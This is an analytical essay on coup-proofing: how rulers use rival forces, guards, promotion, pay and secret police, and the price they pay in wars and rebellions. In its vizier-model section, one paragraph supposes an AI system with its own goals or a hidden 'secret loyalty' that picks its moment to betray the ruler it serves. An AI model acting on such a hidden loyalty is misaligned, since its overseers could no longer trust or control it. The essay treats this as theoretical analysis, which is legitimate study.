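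The case studies probably overstate the role of resistance a little, relative to coordination, because a firefight at the palace leaves witnesses and memoirs, while a plot that nobody dared to discuss with the guard's commander leaves no trace and can't be among the sixteen attempts. But if rival forces stifled many plots, attempts should have become rarer, and De Bruin found no sign of that. The coordination account could still be right, most plausibly if rival forces stop some plots and provoke about as many others.

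Something other than counterbalancing may explain the lower success rate. De Bruin checked whether military strength did, and found that it was only weakly correlated with either counterbalancing or coup success. The plotters' choices are harder to rule out. Officers who face a well-armed guard may wait until they have an unusually good plan, in which case the figures understate how much the guard protects the ruler. But officers enraged by a new militia may act in haste and fail through their own mistakes, and the figures would then wrongly credit the militia with stopping coups that it caused.

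A ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown is the chance of a coup attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. With invented figures, a 4% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance of success give a yearly risk of 2%. A rival force that cuts the chance of success to 35% lowers the risk to 1.4%. But if creating the force raises the chance of an attempt to 6% for a year, the risk that year is 2.1%, slightly higher than without the force. The ruler gets the lower risk only after that year, if he is still in office. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines when dictators can get away with creating such a force.

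De Bruin attributes the extra coup attempts to resentment. Officers see money and status going to a competitor, and some try to seize power before the new force becomes strong. The type of force seems to matter. The risk of an attempt was higher within a year after a ruler created a militia or intelligence service, but she found no statistically significant increase after new presidential guards or militarized police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Mali's ruler built a militia and fell. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard and also fell, so the lack of a significant increase does not show that a new guard is safe.

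New forces may precede coup attempts without provoking them. Rulers who expect a coup are the most likely to build a new force, and they are often right to expect one. The same danger could therefore lead to both the force and the attempt, even if the army didn't mind the force. De Bruin still thinks that new forces provoke attempts, but she concedes that her evidence can't rule out this alternative. Her case is somewhat stronger because attempts follow new militias more reliably than new guards. If rulers' fear alone explained the pattern, there should be no such difference, unless the most frightened rulers prefer militias.

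The economist Gutmann's own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he found De Bruin's results consistent with that view. He wanted to see how her result on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. This is a fair request because researchers have to judge which police regiments or militias could have confronted the army, and those judgments may affect the result.

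### When resistance turns into war

A force's willingness to resist can make a coup fail, but it can also turn the coup into a war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. Guardsmen who expect to lose everything under a new government have less reason than other soldiers to join the side that seems to be winning. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

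Sudan is the most destructive recent example of rival forces at war. Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, partly as protection against his own army, but Dagalo joined the generals who removed him in April 2019. In October 2021, the army and the Rapid Support Forces together arrested the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. They went to war with each other in mid-April 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the conflict partly to Sudan's long history of coups and military rule.

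The case only partly matches De Bruin's finding. The war began between two partners in power who disagreed over merging the Rapid Support Forces into the army, and it would be a stretch to call it a coup attempt that one side resisted. But Dagalo's men faced much the same prospect as a guard after a coup, since a merger would have ended them as a separate force. His choice in 2019 also shows that the incentive to resist depends heavily on what the plotters can offer. The generals needed him badly enough to share power, so he had more to gain by joining them than by defending Bashir.

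### Keeping the ruler out of the plotters' hands

A presidential guard has a narrower task than a militia or a paramilitary army because it only has to stop plotters from reaching one person. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, used 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 to measure how much capturing the leader matters. He counted a leader as captured if the plotters held him at any point, even if he later escaped or they killed him, but not if he was only under siege in his palace.

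Matthews estimated that, with the other factors in his model held at typical values, coups had about an 84% chance of success if the plotters captured the leader and 25% if they didn't. Captors can make a president resign on television, as soldiers in Mali did with Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in 2020, and can stop him from calling loyal commanders. Some of the gap must reflect the quality of the plot, since well-organized officers are better at capturing the president and at carrying out the rest of the coup. Matthews controlled for whether a general led the coup, but that removes only part of this problem.

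Where the ruler had a presidential guard, the predicted chance of capture fell from 55.6% to 28.1%. Even when generals led the coup, it fell from about 69% to 39%. Putting the two sets of estimates together gives a rough idea of what a guard is worth. Without one, the chance that a coup succeeds is

0.556 × 84% + 0.444 × 25.2% = 58%,

and with one it is 42%. This calculation counts only the benefit of avoiding capture, and it assumes that capture itself causes coups to succeed.

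Matthews contrasts two coup attempts to show how guards and rival forces protect a ruler. In November 1960, rebel officers in South Vietnam seized the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, and surrounded President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace. His guard held them off with gunfire while his aides called for help, until two infantry divisions reached the capital and rescued him. In August 1975, President Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 men but no presidential guard. Two battalions attacked before dawn, met almost no resistance at his house and killed him, while other rebels kept the militia from leaving its stations. Diem's guard delayed the rebels, but the delay would have been of little use if the divisions outside Saigon had not come to his aid.

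In Matthews's model, the number of rival forces had no clear effect on whether coup attempts succeeded. The model controls for whether the plotters captured the leader, so its estimate leaves out any protection that rival forces provide by preventing capture. This weakens the result as evidence against De Bruin. The data on rival forces also cover fewer of the attempts.

### When the guard takes power

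Matthews left out attempts in which the presidential guard was among the plotters. That makes sense for a study of how well guards protect leaders from other soldiers, but it excludes the July 2023 coup in Niger from his figures.

General Tchiani had defended the presidential residence during the coup attempt of 2021. Under President Bazoum, the guard shrank from 2,000 men to about 700, according to ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), which also cites multiple reports that Bazoum planned to force Tchiani into retirement within days. The guard has a reason to resist a coup because it expects to lose its position under a new ruler, but that reason disappears if the present ruler is about to take the position away.

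The earlier algebra can include this. It assumed that an officer who stays loyal loses nothing if the coup fails. Suppose instead that he loses D, because the ruler will then dismiss him. Joining is now the better bet when

p > (L − D) / (L + M + W − D).

With the original values for an army officer (L = 6, M = 3, W = 1) and D = 4, the threshold falls from 60% to 33%. A guard commander's threshold is probably even lower, since he already works beside the president and may expect to take the office. Bazoum had good reason to want a smaller guard under a different commander. But cutting it gradually while Tchiani was still in charge gave him a motive and time to prepare.

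Gabon's presidential guard also began as protection against a coup. In 1964, soldiers overthrew President Léon Mba, French paratroopers restored him to office, and French intelligence officers stayed to guard his palace. RANE's *The Devious Art of Securing Influence in Africa* (2016) recounts that one of these officers, Robert Maloubier, then formed a new guard with French policemen, marksmen and trainers. General Brice Oligui Nguema commanded that guard's successor and, like Tchiani, controlled access to the president. On 30 August 2023 he took power from President Ali Bongo, shortly after the electoral authorities had declared Bongo the winner of a disputed election.

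Rulers can set another unit to watch the guard, as Saddam Hussein did with the Special Republican Guard, but that unit then has the same opportunity to turn on the ruler. Whether a guard is worth having depends partly on how often it leads coups itself. If guard-led attempts always capture the leader and so succeed 84% of the time, and all others succeed 42% of the time, guards would have to lead about 38% of attempts to bring the overall success rate back up to the 58% expected without a guard. That is a large share, but the calculation leaves out coups that would not have happened without the guard.

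## How do rulers select, pay and watch their officers?

A ruler who sets one unit to watch another still depends on the officers who command them, so he may try to influence the officers themselves. A plotter must have troops to command, and they must be willing to follow him. He must also expect to gain from the coup and prepare it without being reported. Promotion, rotation, pay and secret police each make one of these four conditions harder to meet.

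### Promoting the loyal

Loyalty-based promotion works even if officers dislike the ruler, as long as a successor would dismiss them. A successful coup would then hurt them, as it did the guardsmen in the earlier example.

Selecting officers by ethnicity requires less knowledge of each man than other ways of selecting for loyalty. A ruler can't observe loyalty, but he can usually tell who comes from his own region or religious community. Everyone else can tell too, so officers from his group expect the next ruler to distrust them, whatever they privately think of this one. A ruler doesn't need to fill the whole army with his own people. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) cites Mai Hassan's research on Kenya, where presidents sent officers of their own ethnicity to the regions where they planned to coerce opponents.

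Choosing officers by kinship or group does not guarantee their loyalty. Rifaat al-Asad sent his brigades into Damascus even though he was the Syrian president's brother. Favouring one group also gives officers from other groups a reason to strike first, which is one way coups recur.

Promotion by merit also makes enemies of the officers it passes over. University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) describes a book by Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel, who traced the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers. Officers whose careers had stalled tended either to join units that carried out repression, to prove their worth to the ruler, or to join coups, in the hope of a better post under the next ruler. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that competitive, professional armies also produce this pressure, because some officers always lose out.

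### Why a capable subordinate is dangerous

A ruler may have to choose between loyal officers and skilled ones. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of this tradeoff. In their model, an enemy outside the palace threatens the ruler, and the ruler's vizier, or chief subordinate, must decide whether to stay loyal or help the enemy. A capable vizier is more useful, but he is also better at judging when he would gain from betrayal.

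An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the logic. Suppose 30% of enemies are strong enough to win if the vizier helps them. He gains 10 by helping a strong enemy, loses 10 by helping a weak one, and neither gains nor loses by staying loyal.

1. A vizier who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 from betrayal, so he always stays loyal.
2. A vizier who judges correctly 60% of the time will sometimes conclude that an enemy is strong. He is then right with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 39%. He needs better than even odds, so he stays loyal too.
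3. A vizier who judges correctly 90% of the time is right about an apparently strong enemy with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79%. He betrays the ruler whenever an enemy looks strong.

In this example, the vizier stops being loyal once his accuracy passes 70%. A ruler who can't change the stakes does best to hire someone just below that level, even if more accurate candidates are available.

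The ruler can try to deter betrayal by threatening a worse punishment, but the vizier suffers it only if the enemy loses. A vizier with better judgment is less likely to be punished, so threats are least effective on the people whose judgment the ruler most needs. To deter a vizier who is right 90% of the time, the loss from punishment would have to be nearly four times what he stands to gain. For one who is right 99% of the time, it would have to be more than forty times what he stands to gain.

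This argument doesn't require the vizier to be human. It requires a vizier who can choose to obey or betray, has something to gain from the ruler's fall, can judge his chances, and has intentions the ruler can't read in advance. An AI system could meet all four conditions if it had goals of its own or a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal. A more capable system like this would better judge when to betray the ruler, as a more capable vizier does. But an automated force that only carries out orders has nothing to gain from the ruler's fall, so competence alone doesn't make it disloyal. The ruler could then buy the best machines available and still face the risk that capable people who hold the control credentials will betray him. This is an inference from the model, and there is no history of automated armies to test it against.

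A rival explanation for why rulers prefer mediocre subordinates depends more on human careers. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. Skilled people can find good positions elsewhere, so they have less to lose if the ruler falls than mediocre officials, who may never again hold so good a post. A ruler would not have this reason to prefer a mediocre machine, unless its designers gave it something like a career to protect.

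In a third model, from Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, a competent subordinate brings the ruler more income but is also more likely to overthrow him, and a subordinate who seizes power must then find one of his own. Gehlbach illustrates the model with three rulers. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man, because a ruler who would probably lose a contest for power has to give away too much to keep an able deputy loyal. Stalin had Molotov, who was neither a fool nor a rival of Trotsky's calibre. Atatürk was supremely competent, so he could keep the equally gifted İsmet İnönü as his deputy. Rulers therefore usually end up with a mediocre deputy, but weak ones may have none.

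These three rulers illustrate the theory but don't test it, since Gehlbach could choose cases that fit. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the vizier model's co-authors called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin (2024) add that a game between a dictator and one subordinate represents a real dictatorship only as well as a principal-agent game represents a large firm. An army has thousands of officers, and whether one betrays the ruler depends partly on what he expects the others to do.

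### What Chinese promotion records show

Testing whether rulers trade skill for loyalty requires measuring the two separately. Mattingly did this for China's People's Liberation Army, using data on more than 10,000 appointments of over 1,200 officers. He treated an officer as loyal to a leader if the two had worked together earlier in their careers, and he measured professionalism by education and combat experience.

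China's leaders generally promoted both personal associates and officers with combat experience, but the mix changed with the threat. They favoured their associates around the protests and leadership splits of 1987 and 1989, and again around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012. The share of generals on the Communist Party's Central Committee with ties to a top leader rose from 21% to 39%. When tension with the United States over Taiwan grew in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23%, and leaders put less weight on personal ties.

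This fits the idea that rulers give up some professionalism for loyalty when they feel unsafe at home. But the evidence covers very few periods of crisis, and other things changed between them. An officer who commanded a company in the 1979 war with Vietnam would have been reaching the rank of general around the late 1990s, whatever was happening near Taiwan. Personal ties are also an imperfect measure of loyalty, because a leader knows how good an officer is if they have worked together. And the records can't show whether these promotions prevented coups, since the army has never tried to overthrow the Communist government.

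Rulers also watch which civilians are close to the army, because an ambitious politician with friends there is dangerous even if every general is content. In *Networks of coercion*, Jost (2025) used 117,000 postings of 34,140 Chinese officers to map their ties to civilian politicians. Leaders placated well-connected civilians by promoting them to lower-tier bodies, but kept them out of the top institutions from which they could have mounted a challenge.

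### Moving officers between posts

Rotation keeps the same officers but separates them from soldiers who might follow them. A commander who has led a unit for ten years has promoted most of its junior officers and knows which of them owe him something. A newcomer can give the same orders, but his men have less reason to obey illegal ones. General Tchiani had led Niger's presidential guard for twelve years when he used it to detain the president.

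When every officer moves on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, officers also can't infer from a transfer what the ruler thinks of them. If he moves only the officers he fears, one who receives a transfer may attempt a coup before he loses his command, as Tchiani apparently did.

Rotation may also help plotters, because an officer who has served in several garrisons has friends in each. *The Shield & Sword of the State* (Choulis 2021) cites a study by Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster which found that military academies increase the risk of coups by giving officers a place to build networks. Rotation should work best against a coup by a single unit, such as a palace guard, and less well against senior officers who need allies across the country. The case for rotation rests on reasoning about how plots work, and the academy study tests only the part about networks.

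### Paying the army

Money can keep an officer loyal if he expects to lose it after a coup. Suppose the ruler gives the army officer in the earlier example, whose threshold for joining was 60%, a privilege worth 2 that a new government would take away. His gain from joining a successful coup falls from 1 to −1, and his threshold rises to

6 / (6 + 3 − 1) = 0.75.

Higher pay doesn't make an officer less willing to join a coup if the plotters would pay him just as well. Soldiers who seize a government can set their own budget, so a general pay rise may secure less loyalty than a house, a monopoly or a smuggling route that an officer keeps only while the ruler favours him.

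A bigger budget can also pay for more officers, any of whom might stage a coup. The founders of the United States worried about this. They cut the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon afterwards to 80 privates guarding stores, with no officer above the rank of captain (Powell 2012, *Coups and Conflict*).

Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, built this danger into a model of the army as a protection racket. Each officer carries a small risk, r, of launching a coup, and the number of officers grows with military spending, S. In slightly simplified notation, the government's welfare is

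U = bS − (c/2)S² − arS − kS.

The first two terms are the value of defence, which grows more slowly as spending rises. The third is the harm from coup risk, and the last is the cost of everything else the government could have bought. The best budget is

S* = (b − k − ar) / c,

which falls as r rises. A government that fears its officers buys less army.

Now let the officers act together. They demand that the budget rise by a proportion t, and threaten to raise the risk of a coup by a larger proportion z if the government refuses. Giving in has a cost, because the budget is then larger than the government wanted and the larger army brings some extra risk of its own. The officers ask for the most that the government will just accept, which is the t that solves

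(z − t)ar = cS*t² / 2.

When r is close to zero, the threat frightens nobody, so t is also close to zero. With invented values (z = 50%, a = c = 1 and b − k = 10), the officers can extract a rise of about 3% if r is 0.01, 9% if it is 0.1 and 24% if it is 1, where r is in arbitrary units. But a threat may also provoke a purge. If the expected harm from a purge would cancel out the benefit of a 15% rise, only officers in the country where r is 1 will make the threat. Purges are common enough for officers to take seriously. Sudduth (2021), in *Purging militaries*, recorded 1,007 purges under 566 leaders in authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005.

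The model therefore predicts that military spending falls as coup risk rises to a certain level, then increases as the risk rises further. Collier and Hoeffler found this pattern in worldwide data, with the turning point at a yearly risk of about 9%. In separate data on Africa, where coups are more frequent, higher risk went with higher spending. They also found that governments at greater risk kept fewer soldiers for a given budget, so each soldier had better pay or more equipment.

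The 9% turning point is much less certain than a single figure makes it look. Successful coups took place in 5.5% of African country-years in the worldwide data, so the average African government was below the turning point, yet African governments behaved as if they were above it. Nobody observed the threats either, and Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that African rulers might have spent the money on presidential guards and other rival forces, which would also raise the budget without any extortion. They reject this explanation because governments worldwide respond to coup risk by cutting spending, but that is little evidence of what the high-risk minority bought.

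### Does the money work?

Researchers disagree on whether military spending prevents coups. In the extortion model, a larger army is more dangerous. Yet Collier and Hoeffler found no significant effect of spending on coups worldwide, and in Africa higher spending lowered the risk of a successful coup. Its effect on failed attempts and foiled plots was weaker, so the money may have satisfied the officers most capable of seizing power. Choulis cites several later studies in which high military spending reduces coup risk. In his own models of autocracies, however, neither the level of spending nor its yearly change had a clear effect, although in one model that compared each country only with itself over time, attempts were more likely after the budget had risen.

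Some of this disagreement probably arises because frightened rulers pay more. If a government raises the budget when it hears of a plot and the plot goes ahead anyway, spending will seem to have caused the coup. Collier and Hoeffler tried to avoid this problem by predicting each country's spending partly from its neighbours' spending. This works only if the neighbours' armies don't affect coups in any other way. But Choulis cites McMahon and Slantchev, who argue that a serious foreign threat makes soldiers more loyal. If they are right, some of the reduction in coup risk that the African estimate attributes to money may be due to the threat next door.

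Paying the army probably helps prevent coups where officers are strong enough to demand the money, but the evidence isn't good enough to say how much. Money can also make it more tempting to seize power. Collier and Hoeffler estimated that raising foreign aid from the average in their data, 5.4% of national income, to the African average of 9.9% increased the risk of a coup by 37%.

### Informers and secret police

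Rulers use pay to try to make officers unwilling to plot, and informers to make plotting dangerous. The Romanian secret police, the Securitate, had about 42,000 informers in 1951 and around 450,000 in 1989, according to Choulis's figures. In some branches of the Soviet army, one serviceman in three reported to the KGB. If a third of the commanders whom plotters approach are informers, the chance of approaching five without meeting an informer is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. With fifteen, it is about 0.2%.

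In 1973, the Greek military government's secret police discovered a plot by naval officers and arrested them before they could act. Surveillance also affects officers who never join a plot. An officer who dislikes the ruler won't tell his colleagues if any of them could end his career by reporting him. Colleagues who feel the same way therefore don't know that he agrees with them, and each thinks the others are unlikely to join a coup.

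Choulis compiled data on secret police in autocracies from 1946 to 2018, counting only organizations that targeted political opponents, answered directly to the leadership and used both spying and violence. Of 117 autocracies, 55 had such a force for at least a year. An autocracy with one was between 2.7 and 4.4 percentage points less likely to have a coup attempt in a given year, depending on the model's other variables. That is a large difference, because attempts took place in only 6.1% of the years in his data. Rival armed forces had no clear effect on attempts in the same analysis, which agrees with De Bruin's finding. Unlike a guard, which can act only once the shooting starts, secret police can stop a plot while officers are still discussing it.

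The result is less secure when Choulis compares each autocracy only with itself. The effect was clear in the simplest such model, but it shrank by almost three-quarters and lost statistical significance when he added the full set of controls. It returned when he dropped the control for military spending, which roughly doubled the number of observations. The missing data on military spending may explain this, or stable autocracies may be better at building secret police. He also identified the organizations mainly from English-language studies, which may have overlooked forces that served short-lived rulers. Because spy networks take time to build, he counted a secret police force only from the year after its creation, so a coup attempt that it provoked in its first year would not be attributed to it.

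Choulis argues that secret police agents rarely betray the ruler, though they could. Many have little education and few prospects elsewhere, so they depend on the regime for their careers. They have also tortured and killed for the ruler, and can expect prosecution or worse if he falls. Training makes up for some of their lack of talent, and interrogators with extensive files don't need to be brilliant, so the ruler may give up less competence here than Egorov and Sonin's vizier model suggests.

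Secret police cut officers off from sympathizers outside the army. Choulis argues that conscription does the opposite, because conscripts keep the army in touch with the rest of society, which can help civilian groups find allies among the officers. He found that conscription made coup attempts more likely under partly democratic governments, which already tend to be unstable. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between countries, conscription added about 7.5 percentage points to the yearly risk under these governments. That is three times the worldwide rate of about 2.5%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Choulis also cites research by Ingesson and colleagues that found no evidence in democracies for the older hope that an army of citizens would restrain its officers.

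## What does coup-proofing cost in war and rebellion?

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) that the measures that make coups difficult also make wars difficult to fight. An officer who thinks there are informers on his staff won't discuss a coup with them, and he may not discuss battle plans either. Under President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam, she writes, a secret political party placed so many informers around senior commanders that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

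### How each practice reaches the battlefield

Talmadge developed the argument in her dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), and the book *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She defines an army as effective if its units hold together, its soldiers can carry out basic tactics, and its commanders can combine different kinds of units in complex operations. She judges effectiveness separately from victory, because Germany fought well in both world wars and lost, while the Soviet Union fought badly in Finland in 1939–40 and won.

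She compares armies in four areas. The table shows the two extremes, and many armies fall somewhere between them.

| Area | Army organized for war | Army organized to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Skill brings promotion, and failure ends careers | Loyalty brings promotion, and success in battle can end careers |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises for small and large units | Few exercises, especially large ones or any near the capital |
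| Command | Officers in the field decide, within one clear chain | The palace decides, through overlapping chains, and officers rotate often |
| Information | Units talk to each other and report bad news | Officers may not confer, and fear to report bad news |

Promoting officers for loyalty weakens an army by passing over able officers who lack the right connections. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear a coup often go further and deliberately hold back officers for their ability, because soldiers and colleagues are more likely to follow a commander who wins battles.

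Training poses a similar danger. Soldiers who have practised seizing a bridge can seize one in their own capital, and an exercise gives plotters an excuse to move armed units towards the city. Talmadge found that rulers who fear coups often restrict training, so they evidently don't share Quinlivan's view that training protects them.

Restrictions on command and information do more harm when several units have to act together. Suppose an attack works only if the infantry, tanks and artillery all act on time. If each does so 90% of the time, all three do 73% of the time (0.9³). If their commanders have to wait for permission from the palace and can't speak to each other directly, each might act on time only 70% of the time, and all three only 34% of the time. The same restrictions hinder plotters who need several units at once, so a ruler can't easily lift them for battle without making a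 coup easier. All these problems come from limits on what people may learn, decide and tell each other, so they might not affect machines in the same way.

### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge looked for pairs of countries that should have fought about equally well. North and South Vietnam had similar populations, incomes and colonial histories, and both were dictatorships whose leaders interfered constantly in the army. The South also had enormous American aid, so a shortage of resources can't easily explain why its army usually fought worse.

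In 1957 the head of the American advisory group in Saigon noted that the government was removing efficient officers. The coup of 1963 made this worse because South Vietnamese leaders believed the United States had endorsed it and came to distrust officers with close American ties, who were often the most competent. After the war, General Tran Van Don said that President Nguyen Van Thieu had kept good men out of leading posts for fear of a coup. Defeated generals have reason to blame their president, but American observers had described the same pattern during the war.

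The army also trained very little, although its American advisers made training a priority. In the first half of 1969, 66% of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions, the units that do most of the fighting, did no training, and only 4% did a month or more. Diem sent orders straight from the palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the general staff. He and Thieu kept separate chains of command for the paratroopers, marines and rangers, so that they could call on one force if another rebelled. The forces therefore struggled to coordinate in battle, and commanders often received orders from several authorities.

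North Vietnam's leaders were no less intrusive, but they had little reason to fear their officers. The country had never had a coup attempt, and many of its leaders held senior posts in both the party and the army. Party membership helped an officer's career, but he also had to be good at his job. Political officers in every unit handled morale and indoctrination, and as the war escalated they learned not to interfere in combat decisions. Units met to criticize their own recent performance, and leaders did not punish people for reporting problems. Some of this evidence comes from the North's official history and other writings by the party, which had every reason to flatter the army, but historians outside the country describe much the same system.

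The strongest evidence comes from South Vietnam's 1st Division. It was stationed near the border with the North, where the enemy was most dangerous, and was too far from Saigon to do much to stage or stop a coup. Thieu gave command to Ngo Quang Truong, who was known as a skilled tactician with no interest in politics. Truong chose battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge found that in the war's major battles the division performed almost exactly as well as North Vietnamese units.

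Truong had also shown his loyalty by leading troops against a protest movement that earlier commanders of the division had supported. Thieu may just have been lucky to find an officer who was both loyal and able, and a country can't staff every division with such men. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that government troops tend to fight less well farther from the capital, and that counterbalancing changes the strength of this effect.

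### Iran and Iraq

Talmadge's other pair, Iran and Iraq, were at war from 1980 to 1988. Iran was richer and had three times as many people, while Iraq had stronger allies and more and better weapons. Both governments distrusted their officers, and both armies performed badly for most of the war.

One of Saddam Hussein's generals later recalled that the rule for choosing officers had become "better a good Ba'thist than a good soldier". Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the posts in between. In a recorded conversation in 1980, a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed promotion only because he was not a party member. Saddam eventually gave way, but he had to decide personally, during a war, whether one good officer could command a brigade.

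Iran began its war with Iraq with an advantage. Units left over from the Shah's army, which had received American training in the 1970s, handled basic tactics noticeably better than the revolutionary volunteers. But Iran's new leaders credited the volunteers with the early victories and pushed the regular army aside. From about 1982 to 1986, neither side could break the deadlock.

Saddam had begun to loosen his restrictions in 1982, after terrible defeats. He promoted officers who had fought well, whether or not they belonged to the party, and reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. He made a larger change in 1986, but only in the Republican Guard. As the Guard expanded and recruited for competence, he let it adopt practices close to those of an army organized for war, while most other units kept the old restrictions. The Guard then won a rapid series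 of battles that ended the war in 1988.

Iraq's ground forces had also grown from about 200,000 troops in 1980 to 805,000 in 1987, and they were using chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers. The Guard got good equipment as well as better officers, so not all of its improvement can have come from the new practices. But Iraq's culture and form of government had not changed, and its soldiers fought much better once Saddam allowed them to.

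### How much more often do coup-proofed armies lose?

Case studies can show how coup-proofing weakens an army, but not how large the effect usually is. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested for this effect in battles between states by comparing how heavily each attacker and its defender had coup-proofed their armies. According to Sudduth's (2016) research review, *Coup-proofing and civil war*, they found that the more an attacker relied on coup-proofing relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defender killed.

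The ratio of the two sides' deaths is a better measure of how well an army fights than one side's deaths alone, but it is still imperfect. Talmadge points out that an army may lose few soldiers because it is very skilled, as the Americans were in 1991, or because it collapses and runs, as the South Koreans did in 1950. If coup-proofing mainly makes soldiers surrender, the ratio may miss much of the harm.

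In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) looked instead at who won wars. They built a new dataset because earlier researchers had often used recent coups to measure relations between a government and its army. By that measure the United States and Iraq looked identical in 1991, since neither had recently had a coup. But American officers accepted that they should stay out of politics, while Saddam had purged anyone who might have overthrown him.

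Narang and Talmadge's new data cover about a century of wars between states and answer thirteen questions, such as whether an intelligence agency watched the army. States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even after adjusting for regime type and material strength. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, or that did much of the work of governing, were about three times as likely to lose.

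"Three times" is probably a rough figure. The Review also reports that every army that excluded officers in this way lost within six months. This seems inconsistent with the case of Iraq, which chose officers for their party and family ties but fought Iran for eight years and won the last battles. Either Iraq is in a different category in the data or the summary simplifies the finding. A pattern with no exceptions is also often based on few cases.

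Narang and Talmadge also found that having paramilitary forces made no significant difference to who won, whereas Pilster and Böhmelt found that rival forces were associated with heavier losses. They could both be right, because a divided army may still win but lose more soldiers doing it. The studies also counted different forces. Some paramilitary forces are border guards or riot police who take little from the army, while Pilster and Böhmelt tried to count only ground forces that could confront a coup. Overall, the evidence that choosing officers for loyalty loses wars is stronger than the evidence that having rival forces does.

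### Do weak states simply do both?

Poor and divided countries have more coups, so their rulers have more reason to coup-proof. These countries also have fewer trucks, fewer educated recruits and less tax revenue, so they would often lose wars even without coup-proofing. Coup-proofing and defeat could therefore be correlated without one causing the other.

Narang and Talmadge adjust for material strength, which answers part of this objection. But they can't adjust for differences that nobody has measured well, such as whether officials do their jobs honestly. Comparing matched countries removes more of these differences, but no two countries match completely. North Vietnam's leaders, for example, had won a war of independence, while many of the South's officers had served in the French colonial army. Nationalism and a better political network gave the North advantages.

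The best evidence comes from comparing units of the same army, or the same unit at different times. South Vietnam's 1st Division served the same government as the rest of the army, with the same economy and colonial history. The same was true of Iraq's Republican Guard before and after 1986. State weakness can't explain why some units fought well, or why they improved within a couple of years. But rulers chose which units to free from restrictions, and may have chosen those with the best prospects. The comparisons make it very likely that coup-proofing does harm, but they may exaggerate how much.

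Another problem with the statistical tests is that states don't enter wars at random. Powell found in his dissertation that coup-proofing makes leaders less likely to start disputes with other countries. If so, more of the wars that coup-proofed states fight may be ones an enemy chose because it expected to win, which would make coup-proofed armies look less effective than they are.

### Trading coups for civil wars

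Most rulers face rebels more often than foreign armies. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, argues that leaders who protect themselves from the most likely way of losing power expose themselves to other ways of losing it. He tested this on 49 African states between 1970 and 2000, using Pilster and Böhmelt's count of ground forces capable of deterring a coup. He counted a civil conflict as beginning in any year when fighting between the government and a new opponent killed at least 25 people.

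| Ground forces able to deter a coup | Chance that a civil conflict begins in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

These figures describe a country that is typical in other respects, such as income, population and mountainous terrain. Each extra force multiplied the odds of a new conflict by about 1.7. The estimate is fairly imprecise. In Powell's main model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.06 to 2.8, and in three of his seven versions the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models also compare different countries, so the higher odds could arise because governments with many armed forces had more rebellious populations to begin with.

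Powell describes several ways coup-proofing could help rebels. Money and weapons go to the guard, and the regular army, which has to fight the rebels, gets what is left. Divided forces also coordinate badly. During one of the Shaba conflicts in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), the air force accidentally bombed soldiers on its own side. Purges can help rebels too. An officer who loses his post because of his ethnic group still has military knowledge and contacts, and he and his relatives now have a grievance. Powell's estimates rely on a count of armed forces, which doesn't record purges, so they may miss some of the harm.

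A ruler may also keep good troops away from the fighting, because troops fighting rebels in a distant province can't guard the palace. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire had a presidential division with better training and resources than the regular army, but he refused to send it to the Shaba conflicts or the first Congo War. His choice worked for a long time, but the rebels in the first Congo War overthrew him.

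Other rulers leave office before their coup-proofing does its damage. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone built up an internal security force with Cuban advisers and modern weapons, and eventually disarmed the regular army. He held power for seventeen years and gave it up peacefully. His strategy worked well for him but was terrible for the country, which fell into civil war under his successor.

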